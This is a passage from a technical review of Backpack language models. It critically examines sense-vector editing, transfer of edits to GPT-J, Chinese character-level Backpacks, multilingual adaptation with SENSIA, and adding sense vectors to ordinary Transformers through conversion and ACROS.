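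Under the strictest limit, sense finetuning did almost no damage on any of these tests. Under the loosest limit, it raised the model's loss by 7.2 nats on definitions and by 5.4 nats on ordinary sentences with the edited subjects and verbs. These are totals over whole continuations, and an increase of 7.2 nats makes a definition about 1,300 times less likely. Under the same limit, full finetuning did almost no damage on either test, and LoRA raised the loss on definitions by 2.1 nats. So sense finetuning achieves part of its larger gain under loose limits by making the model worse at predicting related text, and the general limit hardly detects this damage.

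The pronoun edits caused no measurable damage at any limit. After "sheriff" becomes neutral between "he" and "she", the model can still copy the pronoun the text has already used.

### Adding a Backpack's edits to GPT-J

A 170-million-parameter Backpack is too weak to be of much practical use, so Hewitt and colleagues transferred its edits to a better model. They chose the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J because it uses the same tokens. Both models process the text. The program then subtracts the original Backpack's log-probabilities from the edited Backpack's, multiplies the difference by a number $\beta$ and adds the result to GPT-J's log-probabilities.

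The sense weights are the same in both versions of the Backpack, so every term without an edited sense cancels. Apart from a constant that the final softmax removes, the logit of a token $w$ becomes

$$u_w = u_w^{\text{GPT-J}} + \beta \sum_{j \le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\,\big(E_w\cdot\Delta(x_j)_\ell\big)$$

where $\Delta(x_j)_\ell$ is the correction to that sense vector. GPT-J's own parameters don't change, and its predictions stay exactly the same when the text has no edited token. The trunk needs to run only once, since both versions share its output. The researchers kept $\beta$ as close to 1 as the limit on general error allowed.

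| Dataset | GPT-J before | LoRA, strictest limit | With Backpack, strictest | LoRA, middle limit | With Backpack, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 42.8% | 3.5 | 4.2 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives | 13.6% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Stereotypes | 68.9% | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Pronouns | 13.6% | 0.3 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Verb agreement | 54.5% | 2.0 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 18.1 |
| New entities | 47.8% | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
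| Average | 40.2% | 1.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 5.6 |

In the strictest setting, corrections from the Backpack, which is one thirty-fifth of GPT-J's size, improved GPT-J by 4.1 points on average. Editing GPT-J itself with LoRA improved it by 1.0 point, and full finetuning gave no improvement. Under the middle limit, LoRA did slightly better than the Backpack's corrections on average and far better on facts. Under the loosest limit, full finetuning gained 11.5 points, LoRA 10.8 and the Backpack's corrections 8.3.

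Two details of the setup may have hurt GPT-J's results. The researchers tried only 10 combinations of training settings for GPT-J, compared with 25 for the Backpack, although they had found all the methods very sensitive to these settings. They also trained GPT-J with 16-bit numbers and the Backpack with 32-bit ones, and 16 bits may be too few to record the tiny parameter changes that the strictest limit allows. Precision can't be the whole explanation, because full finetuning also achieved very little on the 32-bit Backpack.

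Repeating this with a current model would require training a Backpack on that model's vocabulary, since the logits can be added only if both models score the same tokens. Two papers from 2026 cite sense finetuning but don't test it. Cruz and Aji instead raised the probability of substitutes for a word in an adapted Transformer, and Skianis and colleagues tested only edits for gender bias. Their differential Backpack would be a harder case for sense finetuning, because a correction that taught the model to write "Yaren" would have the opposite effect wherever the sense's weight is negative.

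## Backpacks for Chinese characters and for other languages

A word is harder to edit in a Backpack when it spans several tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer splits most Indonesian or Turkish words into several tokens, and a model that reads Chinese one character at a time has no single token for most Chinese words because they are two or more characters long.

Two groups have tried Backpacks outside English. At a workshop in December 2023, Sun and Hewitt presented a Chinese Backpack that uses one token per character. In 2026, Cruz and colleagues adapted an English Backpack to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish without changing its tokens.

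### Training on characters

Sun and Hewitt trained Backpacks of two sizes on 14.3 gigabytes of Chinese encyclopedia articles, news, and questions and answers. They compared each with a Transformer the size of its trunk. They measured perplexity and also used a cloze test of 4,827 passages, each at least 150 characters long, in which the model has to supply the last significant word. "Top three" means the right word was among the model's three best guesses.

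| Model | Perplexity | Cloze, first guess | Cloze, top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, 27 million parameters | 16.25 | 2.98% | 7.46% |
| Transformer, 18 million | 16.66 | 2.44% | 5.51% |
| Backpack, 134 million | 9.18 | 4.16% | 10.60% |
| Transformer, 104 million | 8.87 | 4.27% | 10.42% |

The larger Backpack has 29% more parameters than its Transformer and slightly worse perplexity. The two models' cloze scores differ by only five passages on the first guess and nine in the top three. The smaller Backpack beat its Transformer, so the advantage disappeared as the models grew, much as it did in English. These perplexities are per character, so they can't be compared with the English ones.

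The Backpacks were harder to train. *Nano Backpack Language Model on Chinese Characters*, an earlier student project by Sun, describes the problems. In the first attempt, the network that computes the sense vectors lacked a rescaling step and a shortcut around its second layer, and the gradients, which determine how far each parameter moves during training, grew out of control. In the second attempt, Sun mistakenly added a rescaling step just before the logits, so the model was no longer log-linear. The final version has a shortcut that copies the output of the network's first layer into every sense vector. Larger batches also helped, presumably because one bad passage then has less influence on each training step.

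A small model with 64 senses was too unstable to finish training. Halfway through, its perplexity was 15.10, compared with 17.46 for the 16-sense version and 17.83 for the Transformer. Sun argues that a character needs more senses than a word does because its vectors must also encode how it combines with other characters. But going from 16 to 64 senses also roughly doubled the model's size, which may explain some of the improvement.

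### How characters add up to a word

Some sense indices specialised in completing words. Sense 10 of 天 ("sky" or "day") makes 津 more likely, which completes the name of the city Tianjin, and 涯, which completes a word for a distant land. Sense 12 of 天 makes characters for "early", "night" and "wake up" more likely. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar division in English, where one sense index predicts the next piece of a word and another encodes relatedness.

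The meaning of a whole word has to come from the sum. Suppose a word consists of the characters $a$ and $b$. Together they contribute this much to sense $\ell$ of the prediction at position $i$:

$$\alpha_{\ell ia}\,C(a)_\ell + \alpha_{\ell ib}\,C(b)_\ell = (\alpha_{\ell ia}+\alpha_{\ell ib})\,\big[\,r\,C(a)_\ell + (1-r)\,C(b)_\ell\,\big], \qquad r = \frac{\alpha_{\ell ia}}{\alpha_{\ell ia}+\alpha_{\ell ib}}$$

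Here $r$ is the first character's share of the word's weight. If $r$ is the same in every context, the vector in square brackets is fixed, so the word in effect has its own sense vector, and context changes only that vector's weight. If $r$ varies, the direction of the word's contribution changes with context.

Sun and Hewitt tested this on 120 compound words, 102 loanwords and 104 idioms. They put each into seven short prompts, such as "About …," and "In TV, it is said that …", and measured separately for each sense how far each character's share differed from its average.

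| Type of word | Within 10% | 10% to 20% | More than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound words | 69.5% | 26.6% | 4.1% |
| Loanwords | 60.6% | 29.6% | 9.8% |
| Idioms | 84.9% | 13.9% | 1.2% |

All 16 senses of 手机 ("telephone", literally "hand machine") varied by at most 10%, while nine of the 16 senses of 孤独 ("lonely") varied by more than 20%. Sun and Hewitt don't know why some words are so much less stable than others.

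The shares are fairly stable, but it isn't clear that this has anything to do with words. Neighbouring characters that don't form a word might also have stable shares, and the experiment didn't test any. The prompts are also short and neutral, so little in them could shift the weight towards one character. The high score for idioms may be partly an artefact. An idiom usually has four characters, so each has a share of about a quarter, and if the percentages are percentage points, a small share has less room to vary. For the other two types, Sun reported the opposite order in the earlier project, with loanwords more stable than compounds.

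A model's prediction of an idiom can be hard to interpret even when the weights are stable. The Chinese idiom 画蛇添足 ("drawing legs on a snake") means spoiling something by adding to it. Given the first three characters, the model correctly predicts the fourth, 足 ("foot"), but no single sense vector of those three characters gives 足 an unusually high score, whether the model has 16 or 64 senses. The attributions are still exact, but they are spread across many small contributions.

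For the usual similarity tests, Sun and Hewitt represented each word as the average of its characters' vectors. The table gives the correlation with human ratings on two Chinese lists of 240 and 297 word pairs.

| Vectors | 240 pairs | 297 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack, 27 million, sense 14 | 0.335 | 0.226 |
| Transformer embeddings, 18 million | 0.164 | 0.271 |
| Backpack, 134 million, sense 9 | 0.384 | 0.426 |
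| Transformer embeddings, 104 million | 0.225 | 0.334 |
| word2vec trained on whole words | 0.561 | 0.626 |

The Backpack did better than Transformer embeddings in three of the four comparisons, but it had the advantage of 16 senses per character to choose from, while the Transformer had one embedding. Both trailed word2vec by a wide margin. An average of character vectors can't represent a word whose meaning is unrelated to its parts. For example, the characters of 马赛克 ("mosaic") stand for its sound, and on their own mean roughly "horse", "contest" and "overcome".

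### Editing a word through one of its characters

Sun and Hewitt edited one character of each Chinese profession word to reduce gender bias. They used the same procedure and measure as the English experiment, so a score of 1 means "he" (他) and "she" (她) are equally likely in every prompt.

| Word and edited character | Transformer | Transformer, gender direction removed | Backpack | Sense 15 halved | Sense 15 removed |
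|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier ("arms") | 70.32 | 55.55 | 58.13 | 34.95 | 21.34 |
| Police ("alert") | 20.93 | 20.47 | 23.62 | 14.90 | 9.47 |
| Actor ("act") | 6.58 | 6.19 | 4.92 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Teacher ("teach") | 2.45 | 2.40 | 4.69 | 4.13 | 3.65 |

The edit cut the ratio for "soldier" by nearly two thirds, but the more likely pronoun was still 21 times as probable as the other. The edit had little effect for "actor" and "teacher", where the bias was already much smaller. Removing the sense from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one, which surprised Sun and Hewitt. The second removal may have overcorrected or removed something that was counteracting the bias.

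Editing a character affects every word that contains it. In the earlier project, Sun removed one sense of 兵 ("arms"), and the ratio fell from 27.3 to 16.4 for "soldier" and from 8.8 to 6.8 for "paratrooper". This is useful if the words share the bias, but the edit also changes words that have nothing to do with a person's job, and neither study measured the effect on those words.

The paper is inconsistent about which sense it removed. It names sense 3 as the largest source of bias and describes reducing its weight, but then reports results for removing sense 15. The student project removed sense 3 from a different model, so the mention of sense 3 is probably left over from that text. Sun and Hewitt also looked for one sense index to reduce in every character. Reducing sense 3 helped with "police" but not with other words. They suspect that a small model with limited training spreads gender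 over several senses. Anyone editing this Backpack would have to find the right sense for each character separately.

In another experiment, Sun and Hewitt changed the balance between the characters in a word, such as 沙 ("sand") and 滩 ("beach") in 沙滩 ("beach"). They multiplied one character's contribution by four while keeping the word's total contribution the same, which would turn an even split into 80:20. The table shows how the probabilities of some related characters changed, where 1 means no change.

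| Amplified character | particle | castle | dune | people | sea | bask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 沙 ("sand") | 1.74 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 滩 ("beach") | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.48 |

With "sand" amplified, the model wrote about piles of sand on the beach, and with "beach" amplified, it wrote about people fishing by the sea. The shifts are modest and the paper tabulates only this word, but all the shifts go in the expected direction. A word like "mosaic" has no character meanings to amplify, because its characters contribute only their sound.

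### Adapting an English Backpack with translated sentences

Cruz and colleagues call their method SENSIA, for sense-based symmetric interlingual alignment. It takes a Backpack trained on English web text and trains it further on up to two million English sentences paired with their translations. The idea is that the English senses already encode meanings, so the model mainly has to learn which of them the new language's sentences express.

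SENSIA first needs a single vector for each token's senses. It computes one by weighting the token's own sense vectors:

$$e_t = \sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \pi_{t\ell}\, C(x_t)_\ell, \qquad \sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \pi_{t\ell} = 1$$

These weights sum to one over the 16 senses of a single token, so more weight on sense 10 means less on the others. The original sense weights instead sum to one over the context for each sense. The new sum represents what the token means in its sentence, whereas the original sum is used to predict what comes next.

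Training combines three losses. The sense loss turns the pooled sense vectors into one vector per sentence and rewards the model when a sentence is closer to its own translation than to the other sentences in the batch. With $N$ pairs, English vectors $a_n$ and target-language vectors $b_n$, all scaled to length 1, a loss of this kind is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{a_n\cdot b_n/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{a_n\cdot b_m/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{a_n\cdot b_n/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{a_m\cdot b_n/\tau}}\right]$$

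The two terms cover the two directions, from English to the other language and back. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.05 for the sense loss, so a candidate whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to be the match. The context loss does the same with vectors that reflect the whole sentence. The language-modelling loss is ordinary next-token prediction in the target language.

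The balance between the losses changes gradually over three phases:

| Phase | Share of training | Sense loss | Context loss | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 20% | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Joint | 30% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Polish | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

In the polish phase, Cruz and colleagues freeze the sense vectors and the network that weights them so that training for fluency doesn't undo the alignment.

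The pooled vectors may also affect the text the adapted model generates. To test how much the model relies on its mixtures of senses, Cruz and colleagues replaced the learned weights, recomputed each token's pooled vector and passed the sequence through the Transformer to the output layer. Prediction error on held-out sentences rose from about 3 nats per token to nearly 9 when only each token's strongest sense remained, and to about 10.1 with equal weights. Guessing evenly among all tokens gives 10.8. If the model also passes pooled vectors through the Transformer when it normally generates text, nonlinear layers come after the senses, and its predictions can no longer be attributed exactly to individual senses as in the original design.

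### Accuracy beside chance

Cruz and colleagues used three multiple-choice tests, in which the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. In XCOPA, the task is to choose which of two sentences is the cause or effect of a third, and in XStoryCloze, it is to choose which of two endings fits a story. According to *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023), Belebele has 900 four-choice questions about short passages.

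They compared SENSIA with GPT-2 finetuned on the same data, and with a dense alignment method, which makes a Transformer's ordinary internal vectors, rather than sense vectors, more similar for translated sentences. They also compared it with the monolingual models in *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), which were trained from scratch for 350 languages. SENSIA was generally more accurate than the comparable alignment methods and roughly matched Goldfish with a half to a quarter of the text in the target language.

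Goldfish's scores on these tests are easy to match. Chang and colleagues found that Goldfish and other small models, which were multilingual, performed close to chance, and concluded that the tests don't suit models of this size. The table compares SENSIA's Indonesian and Swahili scores with chance and with the average Goldfish score across all the languages in each test.

| Test | Chance | Indonesian, 2 million pairs | Indonesian, 100,000 pairs | Swahili, 2 million pairs | Swahili, 100,000 pairs | Goldfish average |
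|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 50% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 55.2% | 49.4% | 55.1% |
| XStoryCloze | 50% | 52.9% | 51.2% | 54.2% | 51.1% | 52.3% |
| Belebele | 25% | 29.1% | 26.0% | 28.4% | 27.3% | 28.2% |

XCOPA has 500 questions per language, so each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, and the Indonesian result is indistinguishable from guessing. Training on a twentieth of the data lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, which Cruz and colleagues describe as a graceful loss. But the models trained on all the data scored only 3 to 4 points above chance, so the drop erased most of their advantage over guessing.

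How answers are scored matters about as much as the training. Cruz and colleagues tuned two settings for each language and test, one to adjust for how probable an answer is on its own and one to adjust for its length. They kept these settings fixed when comparing model sizes, and the small Indonesian model then scored 47.4% on XCOPA, 50.8% on XStoryCloze and 26.1% on Belebele, which is at chance on average. This is apparently the same model as in the main results, because its perplexity is the same. The comparisons with other models favour SENSIA, because the finetuned GPT-2 and the dense alignment method used the settings that were best for SENSIA, and the Goldfish scores came from the Goldfish paper, which ranked answers by plain log-probability.

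Cruz and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, for Indonesian:

| Version | XCOPA | XStoryCloze | Belebele | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51.6% | 52.9% | 29.1% | 10.58 |
| No sense loss | 48.4% | 52.4% | 25.2% | 13.64 |
| No context loss | 49.8% | 52.3% | 27.8% | 13.83 |
| No language-modelling loss | 50.0% | 48.4% | 23.2% | 77 million |
| No alignment phase | 51.2% | 45.3% | 25.8% | 13.66 |
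| No joint phase | 49.8% | 45.6% | 27.8% | 14.57 |
| No polish phase | 51.0% | 46.5% | 26.9% | 14.55 |

Without the language-modelling loss, the model predicts Indonesian far worse than random guessing over its vocabulary, yet its XCOPA score is only 1.6 points below the full method's. XCOPA evidently measures very little here. The best evidence for the sense loss is that removing it lowers the Belebele score to chance, but this is a difference of 35 questions out of 900, with one training run per version. The perplexities are clearer evidence, since every part of the method lowers them by at least 3 points.

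A grammar test would probably show the differences between the methods more clearly. Chang and colleagues found that Goldfish models averaged 78.8% on a grammar test where guessing gives 50%, ahead of multilingual models several times their size. When Cruz and Aji later applied SENSIA to a model not trained as a Backpack, reading comprehension again benefited less than the shorter tasks did.

The 2- to 4-fold data saving counts only text in the target language, not the English text used to train the original Backpack. The method also needs translated pairs, which are harder to find than plain text. Cruz and colleagues selected theirs with LaBSE, an existing multilingual model that measures whether two sentences mean the same. For a language with little translated text, or one that LaBSE handles badly, training a small model from scratch may be easier.

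### Whether the meanings are aligned

Cruz and colleagues tested more directly whether the English senses had carried over to the new language. They used a program to match words in translated sentences, such as an English noun and its Turkish equivalent, and compared the matched words' sense vectors. The control was the same Backpack trained on the target language with only the language-modelling loss.

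One test compares how a word's senses are arranged in English and in translation. Each word has 16 senses, which form 120 pairs, and the cosine similarity of each pair measures how close the two senses are. If senses 3 and 7 are close in the English word, they should also be close in its translation. The test computes the rank correlation between the two words' lists of 120 similarities and averages it over many words. SENSIA and the control differed by a statistically significant margin, which Cruz and colleagues take as evidence that SENSIA largely preserves the arrangement of the English senses.

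The other test measures alignment across the vocabulary as a whole. It computes the pooled sense vector of every word in 10,000 matched pairs, finds the rotation (or reflection) that best maps the target-language vectors onto the English ones, and then averages the cosine similarity of the pairs.

| Language | SENSIA | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Swahili | 0.42 | 0.31 |
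| Estonian | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Turkish | 0.35 | 0.26 |

SENSIA scores higher in all four languages, but even unrelated vectors would score above zero on this test. A rotation in 768 dimensions has nearly 300,000 adjustable numbers, and the test fits it on the same pairs that it scores. For 10,000 pairs of unrelated vectors pointing evenly in all directions, the best rotation would give an average cosine of about $0.85\sqrt{768/10{,}000}$, or 0.24. This is a rough guide because real sense vectors aren't spread that evenly, but the control may show almost no alignment and SENSIA only moderately more. Fitting the rotation on some words and scoring it on others would show how much of the alignment is real.

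Cruz and colleagues link Indonesian's higher score to its simpler word forms and Turkish's lower score to its long chains of endings. But Swahili also builds long words from many parts, and it scores almost as high as Indonesian.

The English tokenizer makes the claim about meanings harder to assess. The Indonesian word "perawat" ("nurse") has no token of its own, so the model reads it as several pieces that also occur in unrelated words, some of them English. A piece has the same 16 sense vectors in both languages. In their tests, Cruz and colleagues averaged the vectors of a word's pieces, and the training losses compare whole sentences. Averages can match well even if no single piece has a meaning close to that of an English word. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "radio", have the same vectors, which raises the similarity without any learning. This also raises the control's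 similarity, so the gap between the two columns is better evidence than either column alone.

SENSIA may therefore help a model carry over what it learned in English, but an engineer can't edit the Indonesian word for "nurse" on its own, because its sense vectors belong to fragments that other words share, including English ones.

The problem is worst in non-Latin scripts. GPT-2's tokenizer works on bytes, and a common Chinese character takes up three, so a token may be only part of a character. When Cruz and colleagues adapted the English Backpack to Chinese as a stress test, it scored 48.0% on XCOPA, 50.7% on XStoryCloze and 26.1% on Belebele, all close to chance. The Chinese Goldfish model, with a tokenizer made for Chinese, scored 54.2%, 49.4% and 31.4%. Cruz and colleagues limit their claims to languages in Latin script, and suggest retraining the tokenizer while preserving the sense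 geometry. That would be difficult in a Backpack, because every new token needs a new embedding, from which the model computes all of the token's senses.

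## Sense vectors for Transformers that were not trained as Backpacks

Nearly all capable language models are ordinary Transformers, and the largest known Backpack has only 1.4 billion parameters. Sense vectors would be far more useful if they were available for existing models. Researchers have tried extracting them from a trained Transformer's attention heads, converting a Transformer into a Backpack, and adding senses alongside an unchanged Transformer.

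### Reading senses from attention heads

A single attention layer that reads plain embeddings is already a Backpack, so each of its heads has one fixed vector for every token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues used this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) to study small Transformers without feed-forward layers. They multiplied each input token's embedding by a head's value and output matrices, and then by the model's output matrix. The product is how much the head would raise or lower the logit of each possible next token if it attended only to that input token. A sense lens gives the same kind of scores for a sense vector. In a one-layer model, the attention weight scales these scores.

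In a deeper model, later heads receive vectors that earlier layers have changed, so the embedding only approximates their real input. The method can still be informative. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined one head near the end of the smallest GPT-2, after passing the embeddings through the first block's feed-forward layer. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. The head evidently makes the model less likely to repeat a token the head attends to, and it does this on real prompts too.

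Skianis and colleagues tested whether such vectors could replace learned senses. They applied the matrices of every head in two models to the plain embeddings, then ran the word similarity tests on the results. Each score is for the best single head or sense:

| Vectors | Number per token | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of a 14-block Transformer | 112 | 0.322 | 0.179 | 0.493 | 0.475 |
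| Heads of an 8-block trunk | 64 | 0.365 | 0.249 | 0.559 | 0.552 |
| Learned senses, differential Backpack | 16 | 0.441 | 0.337 | 0.726 | 0.731 |

The learned senses did better than the heads on all four tests, even though there were four to seven times as many head vectors to choose from. On SimLex-999, the heads did no better than a Backpack's raw embeddings, which scored about 0.37. The heads might have done better with embeddings processed as in *Copy Suppression*, which are closer to what later heads receive.

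Even with better vectors, the Transformer would be harder to edit than a Backpack. Rebuilding a Transformer's output from the fixed vectors gave an 85% error, so most of what determines a prediction lies outside them. A change to one head's vector for "CEO" would also pass through all the later layers before reaching the logits, which is also why embeddings are hard to edit.

### Converting a Transformer into a Backpack

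Cruz and Aji converted SmolLM2-360M, a small open English model with 960-dimensional vectors, into a Backpack. They kept the trained Transformer and added a network that computes sense vectors, 32 per token in the main version. A weighted sum of these vectors replaced the Transformer's final vector as the input to the output matrix.

They tried several ways of training the converted model, including continued next-token training and distillation, in which the model also learns to match the original model's probabilities. They also ran distillation with the trunk and output matrix frozen, so that only the new parts could change. The table gives perplexity on English sentences from FLORES, a translation benchmark, and accuracy on LAMA, a test of predicting the missing word in factual statements.

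| Model | Perplexity | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original SmolLM2-360M | 25.1 | 31.6% |
| Converted, continued training | 356.9 | 7.0% |
| Converted, distillation | 196.3 | 4.2% |
| Converted, distillation with frozen trunk | 236.9 | 12.5% |
| Same, with 8 senses | 826.0 | 5.2% |

The sense vectors differed from one another, but they weren't very good. In the frozen version with 32 senses, their correlation with the WordSim-353 ratings was only 0.139.

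Cruz and Aji's explanation is that 32 senses are too few. They describe the converted model's output as a weighted average of $K$ vectors:

$$h = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k v_k, \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

With $K = 32$, all the information for a prediction has to fit into the space that 32 vectors span. In a sample of 10,000 of the original model's final vectors, the 32 directions of greatest variation captured 84.9% of the variance, and the top 64 captured 88.3%. Capturing 95% took 287 directions, and 99% took 697.

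The argument has a gap because the formula does not sum over positions. A Backpack sums the senses of every token in the context, so with 32 senses, a context with 31 different tokens can be enough to cover all 960 dimensions. The variance figures also measure how well a single set of 32 directions could represent all 10,000 vectors, whereas a Backpack has a different set of sense vectors for each text. Cruz and Aji concede this point and say their result does not prove impossibility.

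Backpacks trained from scratch are stronger evidence against the explanation. The 350-million-parameter softmax Backpack of Skianis and colleagues has 16 senses for vectors of length 1,024, but its perplexity was only 14% higher than that of a Transformer of equal size. Conversion multiplied perplexity by 8 to 14. If having fewer senses than dimensions were enough to cause that increase, this Backpack's perplexity should also have been far higher than the Transformer's.

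A more likely obstacle is the output matrix, which the original training fitted to vectors computed by a deep nonlinear network. The converted model has to approximate those vectors with sums of fixed vectors. Training a Backpack from scratch can instead adjust the embeddings so that such sums can produce the vectors the model needs.

This would explain the frozen runs, but not the one with continued training. In that run the whole model was apparently trainable, so with enough training it should do about as well as a Backpack trained from scratch. Its perplexity of 357 suggests that training was too short or got stuck. Cruz and Aji also used only non-negative sense weights. Their experiments show that a conversion that uses fairly little compute fails, but not whether a longer or different one would work.

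### Adding senses beside the original model

Cruz and Aji's alternative is ACROS (Architecture-agnostic Residual Induction of Sense Representations), which leaves the original model in place and adds a Backpack's weighted sum to its final vector:

$$H_i = B_i + g\,M_i$$

$B_i$ is the frozen base model's final vector at position $i$, and $M_i$ is the sum over senses, which has the same form as a Backpack's $o_i$. A small attention layer computes the sense weights from the base model's vectors. The gate $g$ is one learned number shared by all tokens and senses. The output matrix turns $H_i$ into logits as usual.

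The gate starts at zero, so the new model is at first identical to the old one. Next-token training can't improve the sense vectors until it has moved the gate away from zero, because until then they don't affect the predictions.

The training loss gives equal weight to next-token prediction and to matching the base model's probabilities. A small penalty discourages a token's senses from pointing in the same direction. Training on 10.5 billion tokens of web text took about 130 hours of computing time on A100 graphics processors. ACROS adds 131 million parameters to the base model's 362 million, but slows its text scoring on a graphics processor by only 3% to 6%.

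Perplexity stayed at 25.1, and factual accuracy rose from 31.6% to 31.8%. The best sense's correlation with WordSim-353 was 0.487, compared with 0.139 for the converted model and about 0.7 for Backpacks trained from scratch.

The model stayed accurate largely because the senses have so little influence. After training, the gate was −0.051, and Cruz and Aji put the sense path's contribution at about 1.7%. Since the sense weights are never negative, the negative gate reverses every sense's effect, so boosting a sense lowers the logits of the tokens at the top of its sense lens.

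### Choosing between dictionary meanings

Cruz and Aji first used the senses for word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The test contains 7,253 words, with candidate meanings from WordNet. For each word, ACROS produces a list of numbers recording how active each of its 32 senses is. They ran each candidate definition through the model in the form "bank: a financial institution" and chose the one whose activations were most similar to the word's.

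| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Base model, most probable definition | 56.24 |
| Base model's internal vectors, same matching procedure | 63.75 |
| ACROS senses | 64.95 |
| Always the first meaning listed in WordNet | 65.2 |
| BEM, a 2020 system trained on labelled examples | 79.0 |

The senses scored 1.2 points higher than the base model's own vectors, a small but statistically reliable difference. Cruz and Aji conclude that the base model already contained the information about meaning and that ACROS makes it easier to access. ACROS uses 32 numbers per word instead of 960. A version with 8 senses scored 64.91.

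ACROS had no labelled examples to learn from, but did slightly worse than always choosing the first meaning. Current systems do much better. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.6 on the same test for a specialised model with 298 million parameters, fewer than SmolLM2-360M has. On a corrected version of a related test, the best large language models choose the right meaning from a list about 95% of the time.

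### Nudging a word towards its substitutes

The steering experiment used 5,161 cases from CoInCo, a collection of words in context for which people suggested substitutes. For "article" in a sentence about a reporter, these include "story", "piece" and "report". The researchers gave the model the sentence, followed by "A context-appropriate substitute for article is". They then multiplied the contribution of one sense of "article" by 1.2 and measured the change in the log-probability of the human substitutes, counting popular ones more heavily.

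For comparison, they edited the base model's final vector directly, changing whichever of its 960 numbers raised the substitutes most. This dense edit was the same size as the sense edit. The last column gives the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit, in ten-millionths.

| Edit | Mean change in log-probability | Cases where substitutes gained | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
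| Best sense, chosen using the human answers | +0.00164 | 100% | 5.7 |
| Sense chosen using the model's own top predictions | +0.00111 | 89.8% | 7.1 |
| Random sense | −0.00001 | 50.6% | 1.1 |
| Best dense edit, chosen using the human answers | +0.01024 | not given | 177 |

The 100% success rate is weak evidence. A random sense works about half the time, so at least one of 32 senses will nearly always raise the substitutes. The 89.8% is better evidence because that method of choosing a sense doesn't use the human answers.

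All the shifts are tiny. An increase of 0.00164 makes the substitutes 0.16% more probable. In one example, boosting a sense of "article" added less than one part in a million to the total probability of "essay", "piece" and similar words.

Cruz and Aji's experiment gives no evidence that sense edits cause less collateral change than dense edits for the same benefit. They describe the sense edits as more surgical because the dense edit had 6.2 times the effect but 31 times the KL divergence. This comparison is misleading because the two edits differ in strength. For changes this small, the effect on log-probability grows in proportion to the edit's strength, while the KL divergence grows with its square. If the dense edit were 6.2 times weaker, its effect would match that of the sense edit, and its KL divergence would fall by a factor of about 39 to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, slightly less than the sense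 edit's 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The practical advantage of senses is that each belongs to a particular word, so an engineer knows which word an edit applies to.

### Other languages and other base models

Cruz and Aji also adapted ACROS to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish, using SENSIA, the method Cruz and colleagues had developed for Backpacks, and the same translated sentences. Before this training, the model picked out a sentence's translation from about a thousand candidates 0.9% of the time. Afterwards it did so 98.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the converted Backpack after the same kind of training. The model's average perplexity in the new languages fell from 107.7 to 7.9, while the converted Backpack's was 79.3 after training.

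The gains on the multiple-choice tests were smaller:

| Test | Chance | Base SmolLM2 | Converted Backpack | ACROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 50% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| XStoryCloze | 50% | 49.2% | 48.5% | 54.2% |
| Belebele | 25% | 23.9% | 24.2% | 23.1% |

These comparisons can't show how much the senses contributed. The base SmolLM2 had no training in the new languages, and conversion had already damaged the other model. SENSIA normally trains the Transformer along with the senses, so much of the improvement may come from training on translated text. An ordinary SmolLM2 trained on the same sentence pairs would be the right control.

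Cruz and Aji tested whether ACROS works with other designs by applying it, with the same settings, to Pythia-410M and OPT-350M, two open models whose internal layers differ from SmolLM2's. Perplexity fell slightly in both. In the steering test, senses chosen from the model's own predictions raised the human substitutes in 81.3% of cases with Pythia and 85.4% with OPT, although the shifts were smaller than with SmolLM2.

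The disambiguation scores were almost the same as before, 64.99 for Pythia and 64.46 for OPT. All these scores are just below the 65.2 for always choosing WordNet's first meaning, so the method may be choosing the first meaning most of the time. Counting how often its choices match WordNet's first meaning would show whether it is. If it is, the similar scores are weaker evidence that the method carries over.

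ACROS did worse with a larger base model. With the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM2, the gate ended closer to zero, at −0.018, and the best sense's correlation with WordSim-353 fell from 0.487 to 0.328. The best sense edits had about half the effect. Making the penalty for similar senses ten times as strong didn't restore the similarity or disambiguation scores, so the senses had probably not become too alike.

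Cruz and Aji blame the training objective. A better base model already predicts well, which leaves less for the senses to improve. The requirement to match the base model's probabilities adds to the problem, because a gate of zero satisfies it perfectly. They suggest rewarding the model for opening the gate, which would give the senses more influence but might reduce accuracy somewhat.

### What the added senses leave out

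In ACROS, the logit of a candidate $w$ has two parts:

$$u_w = E_w\cdot B_i \;+\; g\,E_w\cdot M_i$$

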